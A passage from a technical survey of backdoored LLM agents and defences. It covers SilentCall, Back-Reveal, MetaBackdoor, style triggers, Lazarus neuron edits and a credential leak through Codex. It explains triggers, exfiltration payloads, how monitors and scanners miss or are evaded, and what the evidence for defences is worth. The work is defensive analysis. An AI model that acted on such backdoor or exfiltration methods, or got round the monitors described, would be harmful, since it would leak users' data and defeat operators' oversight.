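The unwanted call now begins in about 3% of cases instead of 0.1%. This is a simplification because a real payload takes many tokens, but it shows how randomness in the output can produce behaviour that would normally require the trigger.

The measured rates were similar. At temperature 2, the six poisoned models made the malicious call on 2.1% to 4.1% of untriggered prompts. The clean models never made it in 12,000 attempts at temperatures of 1.5 and 2. At a rate of 2%, 150 prompts would give a defender about a 95% chance of seeing the payload at least once:

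1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95

A real defender might not recognise the payload when it appears, because the researchers found it by searching for a command they already knew. They suggest using the classifier from their runtime monitor instead, but didn't test this on other payloads. That classifier wrongly flags about 16% of harmless calls, so in 1,000 samples, around 30 malicious calls could be hidden among more than 150 false alarms. There may be even more false alarms at high temperature, which also makes a model's ordinary calls stranger. A defender might do better to look for the same odd command or destination in answers to unrelated requests, but this would work only if the payload is as fixed as SilentCall's.

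#### Checking each tool call before it runs

The runtime monitor checks tool calls in two stages. First, a small classifier with 66 million parameters processes only the call and labels it safe, warning or critical, which takes about 4 milliseconds. If the label is critical, a larger language model reads the conversation and judges whether the user's request justifies the call.

Pallakonda and colleagues tested the monitor on 10,007 shell commands, of which 3,181 were payloads and 6,826 were harmless. The classifier alone caught every payload but flagged 1,116 harmless commands, or 16.35%. Some of these were simple diagnostic commands, while others, such as changes to permissions, can be dangerous and are acceptable only because the user asked for them. Adding the second stage, with a 2-billion-parameter model, reduced the false alarm rate to 1.73% and still caught every payload. A commercial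 model from OpenAI reduced the rate to 0.67% but took almost four times as long.

A second stage can also make detection worse. A second-stage model with 0.8 billion parameters overruled the classifier on two real payloads. In both cases the user had been asking about cloud storage credentials, so a command that uploaded credentials to cloud storage seemed relevant.

##### False alarms at 100,000 calls a day

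A false alarm rate of 1.73% can still mean a lot of work. Take an organisation whose agents make 100,000 harmless calls a day:

100,000 × 0.0173 = 1,730 false alarms a day

At two minutes each, checking them would take about 58 hours of staff time every day. If the agents also made ten malicious calls and the monitor caught them all, only about one alarm in 174 would be real. The organisation could instead let the monitor block calls without human review, but then its agents would often get stuck. A task with 20 harmless calls would have about a 30% chance of at least one wrong block, if the errors are independent:

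1 − 0.9827²⁰ ≈ 0.29

The experiment also makes the second stage look busier than it would normally be. Pallakonda and colleagues report that 42.9% of calls went on to it, but nearly a third of the calls in their test were payloads:

(3,181 + 1,116) ÷ 10,007 = 42.9%

If nearly all calls are harmless, roughly 16,350 of the 100,000 would go on to the second stage, rather than 42,900. The average delay per call would fall from the reported 520 milliseconds to about 200. The 1.73% rate doesn't depend on the proportion of harmless calls, because it is calculated only from them. However, an organisation whose commands differ from those in the test could see a different rate.

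##### One payload, 3,181 times

All 3,181 payloads were the same command. The classifier doesn't receive the conversation, so it got essentially the same input every time and gave it the same score, which means its perfect result amounts to one success. The second stage evaluated the command in different conversations, so its result is more informative, but it still covers only one kind of harm.

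The classifier was not trained on this exact command, but it had learned to label sending out credentials as critical, so the test used a new example of a known type of danger. Even so, at least one harmless command got a higher danger score than the payload. The experiment gives no detection rate for a payload that changes a setting, deletes a backup or sends a plausible e-mail to the wrong person.

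### Monitors tested on varied attacks

Other monitors have faced a wider range of attacks, and they miss some. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, built one that examines shell commands with fixed rules and asks a language model only about unclear cases. On a varied set of commands, its false alarm rate was 0.91% and its F1 score was 85.64%. F1 combines the share of dangerous commands that a monitor catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. If half of the commands were dangerous, as the description of the test set as balanced suggests, the detection rate *d* follows from the two figures:

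2*d* ÷ (1 + *d* + 0.0091) = 0.8564, so *d* ≈ 0.76

CARE would then have missed about a quarter of the dangerous commands. It also doesn't have access to the user's request, so it can't distinguish an upload the user wanted from one a backdoor added.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor in everyday use with a coding agent. Like SilentCall's, it has a fast first stage and a more careful second one. It doesn't read the agent's explanations, because an agent could use them to argue for a harmful call. Anthropic reports a false alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real calls, which would mean 400 false alarms a day in the example above. The monitor missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send out data. It also missed 17% of real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user allowed, but the sample had only 52 cases.

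Neither test used a backdoored model, but this may matter little for a monitor, since a backdoor and a prompt injection can cause the same harmful command. Whether the payload looks out of place matters more. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) describes a defence made specifically for backdoored agents, which compares the user's request with the agent's plan and the plan with its actions. An unrequested upload would probably stand out. The defence has trouble with a shopping agent like the one that Yang and colleagues built, because buying one brand of sneakers still matches a request for sneakers.

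Monitors also often miss harm that builds up over several calls. Such cases made up 17.5% of the misses in the error analysis of *StepGuard* (2026), a monitor that checks each call against what came before. Misunderstood tools and overlooked limits on permission or privacy each accounted for another 17.5%. SilentCall's payload did all its damage in one call, so it didn't test whether monitors catch harm that builds up.

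Better tests need more distinct attacks than researchers often use. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) calculates that reliably detecting a fall in attack success from 60% to 35% requires 62 attack scenarios per condition, but its own collection has 43. Thousands of copies of one payload would not make up for the shortfall. False alarm rates also vary widely between monitors. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) cites one detector that flagged 66.7% of harmless data.

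Since any such monitor will miss something, Anthropic puts most of its engineering effort into limiting what an agent can reach. A firewall that allows uploads only to approved places could stop SilentCall's payload without recognising it as malicious. The firewall would have to approve only the company's own storage, because approving a whole cloud service would also allow uploads to an attacker's account there. An agent that runs without access to passwords and keys would have none to send. These limits can fail too, and Anthropic says many of its most surprising security failures happened in this area.

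## Customer support assistants that leak stored data and system prompts

SilentCall's payload sent out the settings of the computer the agent was working on. A customer support assistant can access customer data such as names, addresses and past complaints, and reads messages from anyone who writes in. In April and May 2026, three research groups published backdoors that could affect such an assistant. One sends out stored user details, one discloses the operator's instructions or e-mails the conversation to a stranger, and one adds unwanted links to replies.

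### From ticket to reply

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a parcel hasn't arrived. The software combines this message with a list of tools and a system prompt containing the shop's rules, such as those on refunds. The model requests the customer's stored record, searches the shop's help pages and writes a reply. The software then sends the reply or shows it to an employee as a draft. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes agents' work in similar stages and notes that this work brings information from different owners into one context.

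| Stage | What a backdoored model could take or change | Where it could go |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming ticket | The customer's message and attachments | An e-mail or a request to an outside server |
| System prompt | The operator's rules and the names of internal systems | The reply |
| Stored customer context | Contact details, orders and earlier conversations | The reply, an e-mail or a request to an outside server |
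| Retrieval | Internal documents | The reply, or a later search request |
| Reply or draft | The advice and links it contains | Customers, employees and saved templates |

An assistant can leak data through its search requests, which is easy to overlook because retrieval is meant to bring information in. If a request goes to an attacker's server, the attacker receives whatever text the model put in it.

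### Back-Reveal: stored details inside a search request

Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, built a backdoor called Back-Reveal that leaks stored user details through an agent's tools. In their scenario, an attacker publishes a fine-tuned model as a specialist assistant for some field. The victim runs it with one tool that reads the stored details and another that contacts outside servers. When a user raises a topic the attacker chose, the model reads the details and sends them out in a request that looks like a search. It can also run the search the user needed, so its answer is still helpful.

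The trigger is a combination of one to five ordinary words from the field, such as the name of a dementia drug, which can appear anywhere in the message. Zhang and Pei tested models with 7, 12 and 20 billion parameters in three fields: video streaming, dementia care and education. The attack succeeded 94.3% to 98.8% of the time. The false trigger rate was about 1% for one-word triggers and at most 0.3% for longer ones. Scores on a conversation benchmark fell by less than 1%.

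The false trigger rates come from 5,000 general questions, few of which would mention dementia drugs or streaming software, so they don't show how often the backdoor activates on questions from the same field that contain only some of the trigger words. An attack counted as a success if the model read the stored details and then contacted the attacker's server, even if the details it sent were incomplete. All the user data was invented, and none of the three fields was customer support.

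For a backdoor to activate often, the attacker has to choose trigger words that the victims use often, which also makes the backdoor easier for defenders to find. A company that tested the model on its own past tickets, with invented customer records, and logged every outgoing request would have a good chance of seeing the payload.

#### Leaks over several turns

The attacker's server also answers the disguised search, and the software passes its reply to the model like any other search result. Zhang and Pei used these replies to keep the backdoor active and to lead the model to ask for details it didn't have yet. A customer who mentions the topic once could therefore have more data stolen in later turns without mentioning it again.

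The figures for this part are estimates, not measurements. Zhang and Pei assumed a profile of ten details, with up to two new ones lost in each successful turn. They estimate that a fully cooperative user would lose about 7.8 details in five turns. A simple calculation gives nearly the same result, using their 97% activation rate and the 81.2% of steering answers that got past the stricter of two filters:

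5 turns × 2 details × 0.97 × 0.812 ≈ 7.9

However, the paper's formula counts a turn only if every earlier turn also succeeded, which gives about 5 to 6.5 details, depending on the filter. For users with a 75%, 50% or 25% chance of continuing at each turn, Zhang and Pei report 5.2, 2.6 and 0.8 details. Neither calculation reproduces these numbers, so they are best taken as a sign that the attack weakens quickly when users don't cooperate.

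In customer support, the first turn may matter more than later ones, because a shop often has a customer's name, address, telephone number and order history before the chat begins, and one successful request could send all of it. The estimate, by contrast, starts with only two details in memory.

#### Filters on search results

Zhang and Pei tested defences that examine search results before the model reads them. Rerankers sort results by relevance and drop the lowest-ranked ones, while NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard look for suspicious content. The table gives the share of the attacker's answers that reached the model.

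| Answer from the attacker's server | Reranker only | With NeMo Guardrails | With LLM Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant information only | 99.9% | 99.2% | 98.8% |
| Open request for personal details | 66.1% | 40.3% | 27.1% |
| Indirect steering | 88.6% | 86.7% | 81.2% |

The filters stopped most of the open requests but little of the indirect steering. Even a perfect filter of this kind couldn't have prevented the first leak, because the stored details have already been sent by the time an answer comes back. The results are therefore weak evidence about defences that inspect outgoing requests, which Zhang and Pei recommend but didn't test. The paper also gives two different version numbers for each filter, which would make the test harder to repeat.

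### MetaBackdoor: a trigger that is only a length

*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026), from the Institute of Science Tokyo and Microsoft, used the length of the model's input as the trigger. Unlike Back-Reveal, it needs no particular words in the conversation.

#### Why an ordinary conversation can set it off

A language model processes the tokens of its input in parallel, so it needs a separate signal for their order. Without one, it couldn't distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". The signal also carries information about the distance between tokens, and therefore about the length of the input. Training can link a backdoor's payload to this information, just as it can link one to a phrase.

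Wen and colleagues tested this on a model whose backdoor made it give a fixed answer to inputs of 90 tokens or more. They took texts of 30 to 60 tokens and changed only the position signal, tripling the apparent distance between tokens. The model then gave the fixed answer every time. Before the change, it had given that answer 24.2% of the time, which was about how often the answer was correct.

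A chat model doesn't store the conversation between replies, so each time the customer writes, the software normally sends the model the system prompt and the whole conversation so far. The input grows with every exchange and can pass the threshold even if each message is short and harmless.

#### Leaks of unseen system prompts

In one experiment, the payload was a copy of the system prompt and the threshold was 64 tokens. The model leaked the prompt in 15% of tests at 60 tokens, 75% at 65 and 100% at 67 and 68. None of these system prompts had been in the training data. The model also copied many prompts made of random characters, so it had learned to repeat whatever instructions it was given rather than recite familiar ones.

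Sixty-four tokens is roughly 50 English words. Many support tickets are longer than that, so an operator would soon notice this backdoor. An attacker would probably choose a higher threshold and then send one long message to get the system prompt. The damage depends on what the prompt contains. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* notes that companies often put business logic and references to internal systems in their system prompts.

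#### The e-mail call

In another experiment, the payload was a tool call that would email the conversation to an outside address. Wen and colleagues simulated ordinary conversations in which the user did nothing to activate the backdoor.

| Length of the conversation | Trials | Model wrote the e-mail call | Call contained the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 tokens | 100 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
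| 500–700 tokens | 46 | 37.0% | 37.0% |
| Over 700 tokens | 32 | 78.1% | 75.0% |

Seven hundred tokens is around 500 words, which a support chat can reach in a few exchanges. The 75% figure comes from 24 of 32 trials, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 58% to 87%. Wen and colleagues counted a leak as correct if the first 30 tokens of the e-mail matched the conversation, so some e-mails may have been wrong or incomplete after that point. They also counted calls that the model wrote, whether or not any software would have carried them out. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

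#### What remains after retraining

Wen and colleagues took a model with the system prompt backdoor and trained it to sort news articles by topic. The backdoor still worked about 40% of the time afterward. The model sorted news almost as well as one trained from a clean start (91.55% against 91.68%), so its performance on the new task didn't reveal the backdoor.

The remaining 40% is higher than the 20% or less that Zhan and colleagues found in their retrained coding agents, perhaps because sorting news has little to do with the behaviour that Wen and colleagues planted. Fine-tuning a model on a company's own support chats might remove more of the backdoor, because those chats would include many long conversations with normal replies, which directly contradict it.

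Wen and colleagues tested such contradictions only on a small scale. In a simpler test, where the payload was a wrong label, they added 100 long examples with correct labels to the poisoned data, and the threshold backdoor still worked 94.9% of the time. But their usual training set had 300 poisoned examples, so the contradicting examples were a minority. In real support data, contradicting examples would probably far outnumber the poisoned ones.

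The number of poisoned examples needed for a leak is also uncertain. Help Net Security reports that 90 are enough to plant the backdoor, but that number comes from the tests with wrong labels, where the average success rate was 91.4%, not from the experiments with system prompts or e-mails.

Three existing defences failed or worked only by accident, because none checks for length as a trigger. Wen and colleagues suggest giving a model requests that differ in length but not in meaning and looking for abrupt changes in behaviour. They didn't measure how well this works. As with the formatting trigger, a tester would also need a clean model for comparison.

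### Natural style triggers: an outsider's ticket

Anyone can write to a support desk, so an attacker can put the trigger in a ticket. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses a writing style as the trigger. In the paper's scenario, a company uses a backdoored model to summarise tickets and draft replies. When an outsider sends a ticket in the chosen style, the model does its normal job but adds a sentence that directs readers to the attacker's website.

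Wei and colleagues fine-tuned four models (7 to 14 billion parameters) on general instructions, without any support data, then tested them on 200 customer support tickets. The ranges cover the four models.

| Style of the ticket | Attack success rate | False trigger rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bible | 97.0–100% | 1.0–2.5% |
| Shakespeare | 94.0–98.5% | 0.5–3.5% |
| Poetry | 93.5–100% | 3.0–17.0% |
| Informal | 81.5–92.0% | 2.0–9.5% |
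| Step-by-step | 86.5–100% | 2.5–36.5% |
| Legal | 88.0–97.5% | 11.0–73.5% |

The backdoor carried over to a task the attacker hadn't prepared for. The legal and step-by-step styles had the highest false trigger rates, perhaps because many honest tickets are formal or list what the customer has tried. With a false trigger rate of 73.5%, the backdoor would hardly be hidden. Even at 1%, a support desk with 1,000 tickets a day would find about ten stray links daily.

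Biblical language is a more precise trigger, but people would find it odd in a complaint about an invoice. Wei and colleagues call the styles natural because the text was predictable to a language model, and they report no test with human readers. The attack therefore works best where the model processes tickets before anyone reads them closely. A filter that looks for out-of-place words flagged at most 2.5% of the tickets in these styles, about the same rate as for ordinary tickets.

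Wei and colleagues also tested a version of the attack that uses hidden instructions instead of fine-tuning, similar to a poisoned chat template. With the biblical style, it succeeded 90.0% of the time on GPT-4 and 31.5% on Phi-4, a much smaller model. They attribute the difference to larger models understanding the hidden instructions better. A scanner for backdoored models identified the payload in 91% of the fine-tuned models, but in only 32% after the researchers disguised it.

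This payload doesn't steal any data. If the reply goes only to the attacker, who wrote the ticket, they get their own link back. The link can do harm only if an employee follows it in a summary, or if the company saves the draft as a template or help article and sends it to other customers. Wei and colleagues describe this spread, but their tests ended with the generated reply.

### Who supplies the trigger

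| Backdoor | Who supplies the trigger | Contact the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Back-Reveal | The customer, by asking about an ordinary topic | A server that the agent can reach |
| MetaBackdoor, e-mail call | Nobody, because the conversation grows by itself | An address that the agent can e-mail |
| MetaBackdoor, system prompt | A customer working with the attacker, by sending a long message | Access to the chat |
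| Natural style triggers | An outsider, by writing in a certain style | Permission to send a ticket or e-mail |

Screening senders might stop some styled tickets, but it can't stop Back-Reveal or the e-mail call, because in those attacks the person who triggers the backdoor is also the victim. Customers can't protect themselves by being careful either, since they have done nothing unusual.

The type of trigger also affects how an investigator can use the logs to reproduce a leak. When a ticket's writing style is the trigger, the investigator can send that single message to the model again. With a trigger based on conversation length, resending only the customer's last message would probably get a normal reply, so the investigator would have to replay the whole conversation.

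### Limits on data, recipients and memory

An operator who can't identify the trigger can still limit what the assistant reads and where it can send data. In the available tests of such limits, outsiders tried to manipulate models that had no backdoor. Other limits have only been recommended or inferred from how the attacks work.

| Limit | Loss it would reduce | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Allow requests only to approved servers | Back-Reveal's disguised search | Tested against prompt injection |
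| Check outgoing data against protected records | Stored details in messages and documents | Tested against manipulative requests |
| Keep tools that read private data apart from tools that contact outsiders | Back-Reveal and similar leaks | Recommended |
| Ask a person to confirm each e-mail | The e-mail call | Recommended |
| Send e-mail only to the address on the ticket | The e-mail call | Untested |
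| Load fewer details and delete old conversations | The amount lost in any leak | Untested |

#### Limits that researchers have tested

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in web pages and asked a small model with no backdoor to summarise them. The model sent out private data in about 89% of 480 runs, and checks on the visible reply missed 95% of the successful attacks. Defences in the prompt gave limited protection, while system and network controls, such as a list of approved domains, were considerably more effective.

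A list of approved destinations could block a request that a backdoor caused, as it could with SilentCall's upload. Zhang and Pei argue that such lists are impractical for general assistants, which need to search widely. But a support assistant may need to reach only the company's help pages, its order system and a few delivery firms. The list would fail if the company approved the attacker's server, for example because the model's publisher recommended it as a documentation service. It also wouldn't stop a leak in the reply itself.

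Shim and colleagues tested a finer control called FlowSeal, which labels each sensitive record with its owner and checks every call that would write or share data. The check runs outside the agent's conversation, so the agent can't skip it. In one attack, an outsider presented a request for private information as joint work on a document, and FlowSeal reduced the leak rate from 52.2% to 0.5%. The leak rate with FlowSeal was at most 3.3% across all the attacks. The agent completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks with FlowSeal, compared with 75.9% under the best competing defence.

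FlowSeal might also stop a backdoored agent, but Shim and colleagues assumed that the agent was trustworthy and didn't test this. Back-Reveal's leak looks like a search, so FlowSeal would have to treat searches as a way of sharing data. FlowSeal also relies on a language model to compare outgoing text with the protected records, and that model might miss the stolen details because they are encoded. It would also need to be a different model from the suspect one.

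#### Limits that remain recommendations

Zhang and Pei recommend requiring special permission for any single run to both read private memory and contact an arbitrary server. They also suggest flagging requests that contain long unreadable strings or data from memory. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends giving an agent only the tools its current task needs, with a preview and confirmation for sensitive ones. Help Net Security recommends human confirmation for tool calls, though a fixed rule that the assistant can send messages only to the address on the ticket wouldn't depend on a person noticing a bad call.

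Restricting an assistant's access to data limits how much it can leak, though it doesn't prevent a leak. To answer a question about a late parcel, the assistant needs the order and its delivery status, but not the customer's date of birth or earlier complaints. Deleting stored conversations when a ticket closes would also reduce the amount of data Back-Reveal could steal.

Shortening long chats before the model reads them would limit what one e-mail could contain, and might keep the input below the length threshold that triggers a backdoor. But the operator doesn't know the threshold, and it can be too low for any practical limit, as with the backdoor that has a threshold of 64 tokens.

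The model has to read the system prompt to follow it, so limiting the model's access can't protect the prompt. Software could compare each reply with the prompt and block long matching passages. This would have caught the word-for-word copies that Wen and colleagues counted, but not a paraphrase or a translation. It's safer to keep passwords and internal addresses out of the prompt. Software could also remove unapproved links from draft replies, which would stop the payload that Wei and colleagues used, but not a false telephone number or bad advice.

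## Small changes to model weights that make a coding agent run an attacker's command

Most of the backdoors described so far came from training a model on poisoned examples. An attacker who can alter a model's stored weights can insert a backdoor directly. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, November 2026) describes Lazarus, a technique from Microsoft that changes fewer than ten neurons in a model to make an agent run an attacker's command when a trigger appears.

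### How a few neurons can produce a command

A language model writes one token at a time. To produce each token, it processes the text so far through a series of layers, and the last layers affect the next token most directly. Each layer contains thousands of neurons, which are small units of calculation. A neuron's weights determine what it responds to and which tokens it makes more likely.

Zeng and colleagues call neurons dormant if they have almost no effect on a model's predictions on ordinary text. In two of the three models they tested, switching off 128 dormant neurons at once had little effect on those predictions. An attacker can therefore reuse a few of these neurons without disrupting the model's normal work.

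In an edited model, one neuron responds to the trigger and makes the first token of the attacker's command the most likely next token. Another neuron responds once the text contains both the trigger and that first token, and makes the second token the most likely. This continues until the command is complete. Each token needs its own neuron, which keeps the command short, but this limit gives little protection because a short command can download and run a script of any length, as in the experiment by Hu and colleagues.

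The edit requires write access to the model's files, which an employee might have before a company releases its own model. A compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could also provide that access, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique.

In February 2026, the researchers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to investigate whether an attacker could plant a backdoor without retraining the model. Claude Code did much of the inventing, including finding the central idea. The researchers then spent months testing the idea and developing defences.

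### An error message as the trigger

TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a demonstration by Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers. He changed ten neurons in Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an open-weight model for command-line work, and asked the agent to repair a web server. The agent worked normally for three turns. When the server then returned a "connection refused" error, the agent issued a command to download and run an outside script.

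A tester who changes only the wording of the request could miss this backdoor indefinitely, because the error appears only after the agent has started work, and only if a service is down. Test environments usually contain working services, since testers want to know whether the agent can finish the task. A test that asks one question and grades one answer ends before the fourth turn.

The payload also looks fairly natural when it appears, because someone who has just seen a connection fail may expect the agent to download something to fix it.

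On the other hand, "connection refused" is a common error, and a common trigger is easier to meet by accident. Suppose it appears in 5% of an organisation's ordinary agent tasks. Sixty complete trial tasks would then have about a 95% chance of including it at least once:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

The testers would still have to notice the command, so they should log everything the agent runs. They could also take recorded sessions, replace normal tool results with error messages, and check the agent's next command. This takes much less work than breaking a real server in every possible way, but it covers only the errors that somebody thinks to include. Testers might never include a rare error or the name of one company's database server.

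### How reliable the edits were

The server repair was a single demonstration and gives no success rate. In their main experiments, Zeng and colleagues used a harmless payload that printed a fixed message. They placed the trigger either in the user's request or in text that appeared while the agent was working, such as tool output. The table covers the second case.

| Model | Neurons changed | Examples used | Attack success rate |
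|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% |

These figures come from sessions recorded with the unedited model. The researchers checked what the edited model would write after the trigger in each session. A live agent would reach the trigger through its own earlier steps, which might change the result. The standard sessions were also short, with at most two calls to the model. Zeng and colleagues ran a further test with eight calls and suggest that the attack on the larger models may need more examples in that setting.

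The Lazarus paper describes the method as needing no model training, which is true of its basic version. The rates in the table come from a version that adds a few hundred small training steps to the edited neurons only. The basic version also succeeded in most settings, but it often disturbed the model's ordinary output much more.

The complete payload never appeared in 2,169 untriggered sessions with the smaller model. By a common rule of thumb, the true false trigger rate could still be as high as about 0.14%:

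3 ÷ 2,169 ≈ 0.0014

Those sessions also give little evidence of how often a neuron set to respond to "connection refused" would also respond to a different network error in similar work. A simple classifier could use the preceding text to guess better than chance whether a session would contain the trigger, so triggered and untriggered sessions differed in more than the trigger.

Ordinary benchmarks showed small losses at most. The unedited Qwen model solved 41 of 88 command-line tasks, and each of two edited versions solved 37. With one attempt per task, chance could easily explain a four-task difference. On two sets of competition mathematics problems, the edited versions scored between 0 and 4 percentage points lower on a single attempt.

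An attacker who publishes a model for anyone to download must also account for differences between agent programs. Each program runs a command only if the model writes it in the format that program expects. Zeng and colleagues made one edit to Qwen that was meant to work across formats. The edited model produced the complete command in 75% of cases for one agent program and 26% for another. For a program whose format was not among the examples, the rate was 40%. A backdoor in a published model could therefore succeed far less often than the earlier rate of 98.8%, though it may need to succeed only once.

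### A leak through the Codex coding agent

A conventional fine-tune can also make a coding agent act against its user. In October 2026, ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned* described a backdoored model with 7 billion parameters running inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When a trigger phrase appeared, the agent leaked the project's credentials. The model came from outside OpenAI, but Codex supplied its tools, and a user who connects an outside model to those tools also lets it run commands.

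*Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026) reports that a backdoored coding agent downloaded and ran a script that sent out the project's .env files, where programmers often keep passwords and access keys. The attack had a reported success rate of 100%, with no false triggers on clean prompts, and training cost less than $50.

ProjectDiscovery doesn't state in its summary how many clean prompts it used. With 20 prompts, the true rate of false triggers could be as high as 14%, but with 1,000 it would probably be below 0.3%. ProjectDiscovery also sells security testing, so it has a commercial reason to show that such attacks are easy. The demonstration does establish that an ordinary agent program will carry out the whole theft once the model writes the right command.

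The "abliterated" models in ProjectDiscovery's title are altered copies that no longer refuse requests. ProjectDiscovery says they are the most popular reason for downloading modified weights without checking them. People who download these models expect the weights to differ from the original's, so a difference alone won't alarm them.

### Comparing a model with its declared original

If a publisher claims that a copy of a model is unmodified, users can easily check by comparing the file's cryptographic hash with the one from the original developer. The hash is a short fingerprint computed from the whole file, so altering even one neuron would change it.

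A fine-tuned copy won't match the original, so the user has to examine how the weights differ. Ordinary fine-tuning makes small changes to very many weights, while Lazarus makes large changes to a few groups of them. Microsoft recommends comparing each model with its declared original before deployment and again after every update, according to Help Net Security. The comparison for SilentCall also needed a clean model trained in the same way.

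The comparison looks for a few large changes, a pattern typical of Lazarus. It could miss SilentCall and the model in ProjectDiscovery's demonstration, which acquired their backdoors through fine-tuning, so their changes are probably spread out like those of a harmless fine-tune. It would also miss a poisoned chat template unless the user compares every part of the download. If an employee edited the model before its first release, the official original contains the backdoor too.

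One older defence removes neurons that stay inactive on normal data and then fine-tunes the model. This might break the chain that Lazarus depends on, since its edited neurons are mostly inactive until the trigger appears. But Zeng and colleagues caution that although low activity before the edit makes these neurons candidates for removal, a particular removal rule might not select them.

### AI auditors and their false alarms

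Microsoft also suggests asking advanced AI agents to inspect a model's weights. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, objects that Microsoft's article gave no detection rates, false alarm rates or costs for such audits. He adds that catching experimental edits doesn't show that the audits would work against an attacker who designs edits to evade them.

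In a research paper, Zeng and colleagues gave two AI agents 114 edited models and 103 clean ones, one at a time. The agents could inspect each model's weights and run it, but they had no original model to compare it with and didn't know the trigger.

| Auditor and model | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, edited models | 73% | 0% | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra, clean models | 1% | 0% | 99% |
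| Claude Opus 5.5, edited models | 56% | 41% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, clean models | 2% | 93% | 5% |

When either auditor flagged a model in this test, it was usually right. Their "clean" verdicts were less useful. Astra never cleared any model, and Opus cleared 47 of the 114 edited ones, so its "clean" verdict did not prove that a model was safe to install.

The researchers then built an automatic detector from clues in the AI agents' inspections and patterns they expected from the attack. It caught 32 of 35 edited test models (91.4%) and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%). With so few clean models, the actual false alarm rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 26%.

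Even 9.7% would be hard to live with on a model-sharing site. Suppose that the site scans 10,000 models and ten of them contain a Lazarus edit:

10 × 0.914 ≈ 9 edited models caught

9,990 × 0.097 ≈ 970 clean models flagged

Only about one alarm in 107 would be real. Astra's rates would give about 97 false alarms and seven correct ones, but each audit in the experiment could take up to two hours, so auditing every model that way could take up to 20,000 hours of running time. A site could use the automatic detector to choose which models get the slower audit, though the two methods may make some of the same mistakes.

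Kirkwood's other objection still applies. All 114 edited models came from three originals, and most were variants of one another with different settings. The detector's training and test groups both contained these variants, which made the test easier than detecting an unfamiliar attack. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the detector only on the type of edit they studied. These results are consistent with Papailiopoulos's statement to Help Net Security that reliable detection requires the original weights.

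Tools that search for an unknown trigger don't need to find unusual weights, but they must handle triggers that appear only in tool output.

### Signatures and repackaged copies

A comparison is useful only if the user can find out which file is the original. A developer can help by signing the model, which means combining the file's fingerprint with a secret key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check who signed the file and whether it has changed. The signed record can also list earlier versions and each round of fine-tuning, so users know which versions to compare.

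A signature, like any provenance record, doesn't reveal a backdoor added before signing. An intruder's edits to the weights after the user's first check also go unnoticed, unless the user repeats the check when loading the model. *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that Microsoft is building signatures, origin checks and automatic weight analysis into Foundry, its platform for AI models.

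Repackaged copies often break this chain. Zeng and colleagues note that agents often run a compressed, fine-tuned or merged copy instead of the original release. The usual form of compression is quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits. For a model with 8 billion parameters, going from 16 bits per weight to 4 reduces the file from about 16 gigabytes to 4:

8 billion × 16 bits = 16 gigabytes

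8 billion × 4 bits = 4 gigabytes

This rounding changes almost all of the model's weights a little, which usually lowers its quality slightly. But an attacker can exploit it to make a model that writes secure code at full size and insecure code once somebody compresses it. Because compression is the trigger, a company that tests the full-size model and then runs the compressed one won't catch the problem, whatever prompts it tests.

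The same mistake can happen without an attacker. A developer's safety results, a signature and an audit apply only to a particular file, so they don't cover a smaller copy that an employee downloads from another publisher because it fits on a laptop. The company could compress the verified original itself, test the result, record its fingerprint and allow its agents to load only a file with that fingerprint. It should test again whenever the compression method or settings change.

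The surrounding software has to match as well. The backdoor that Haryati and Zychlinski built did not activate when the model had no command-line tool, so even a careful test of the right file in an ordinary chat window would have found nothing wrong.

### Restricting what the agent can do

The damage from a Lazarus payload depends on what the agent's software allows. Microsoft recommends giving agents only the permissions they need, running their code in an isolated environment, restricting outgoing traffic and requiring approval for high-impact tool calls. The table applies this advice to the two demonstrations to show where each limit should interrupt the attack. It does not report test results.

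| Limit | Server repair | Leak through Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The agent can reach only the broken server and its logs | The agent can't open files that contain credentials |
| Isolation | The downloaded script can't reach the rest of the machine | The script finds only the files copied into the isolated environment |
| Restricted traffic | The download fails | The download fails, and so does the upload |
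| Approval | A person sees a request to run code from an unfamiliar address | The same |

Isolation gives little protection if the isolated environment contains the project's real passwords, which can happen when a developer copies a whole project folder into it. Approval works less well when people see many prompts, as Anthropic found with its own users. An organisation should therefore require approval only for calls that could do serious damage, such as running downloaded code or changing permissions, and allow routine calls such as reading a log.

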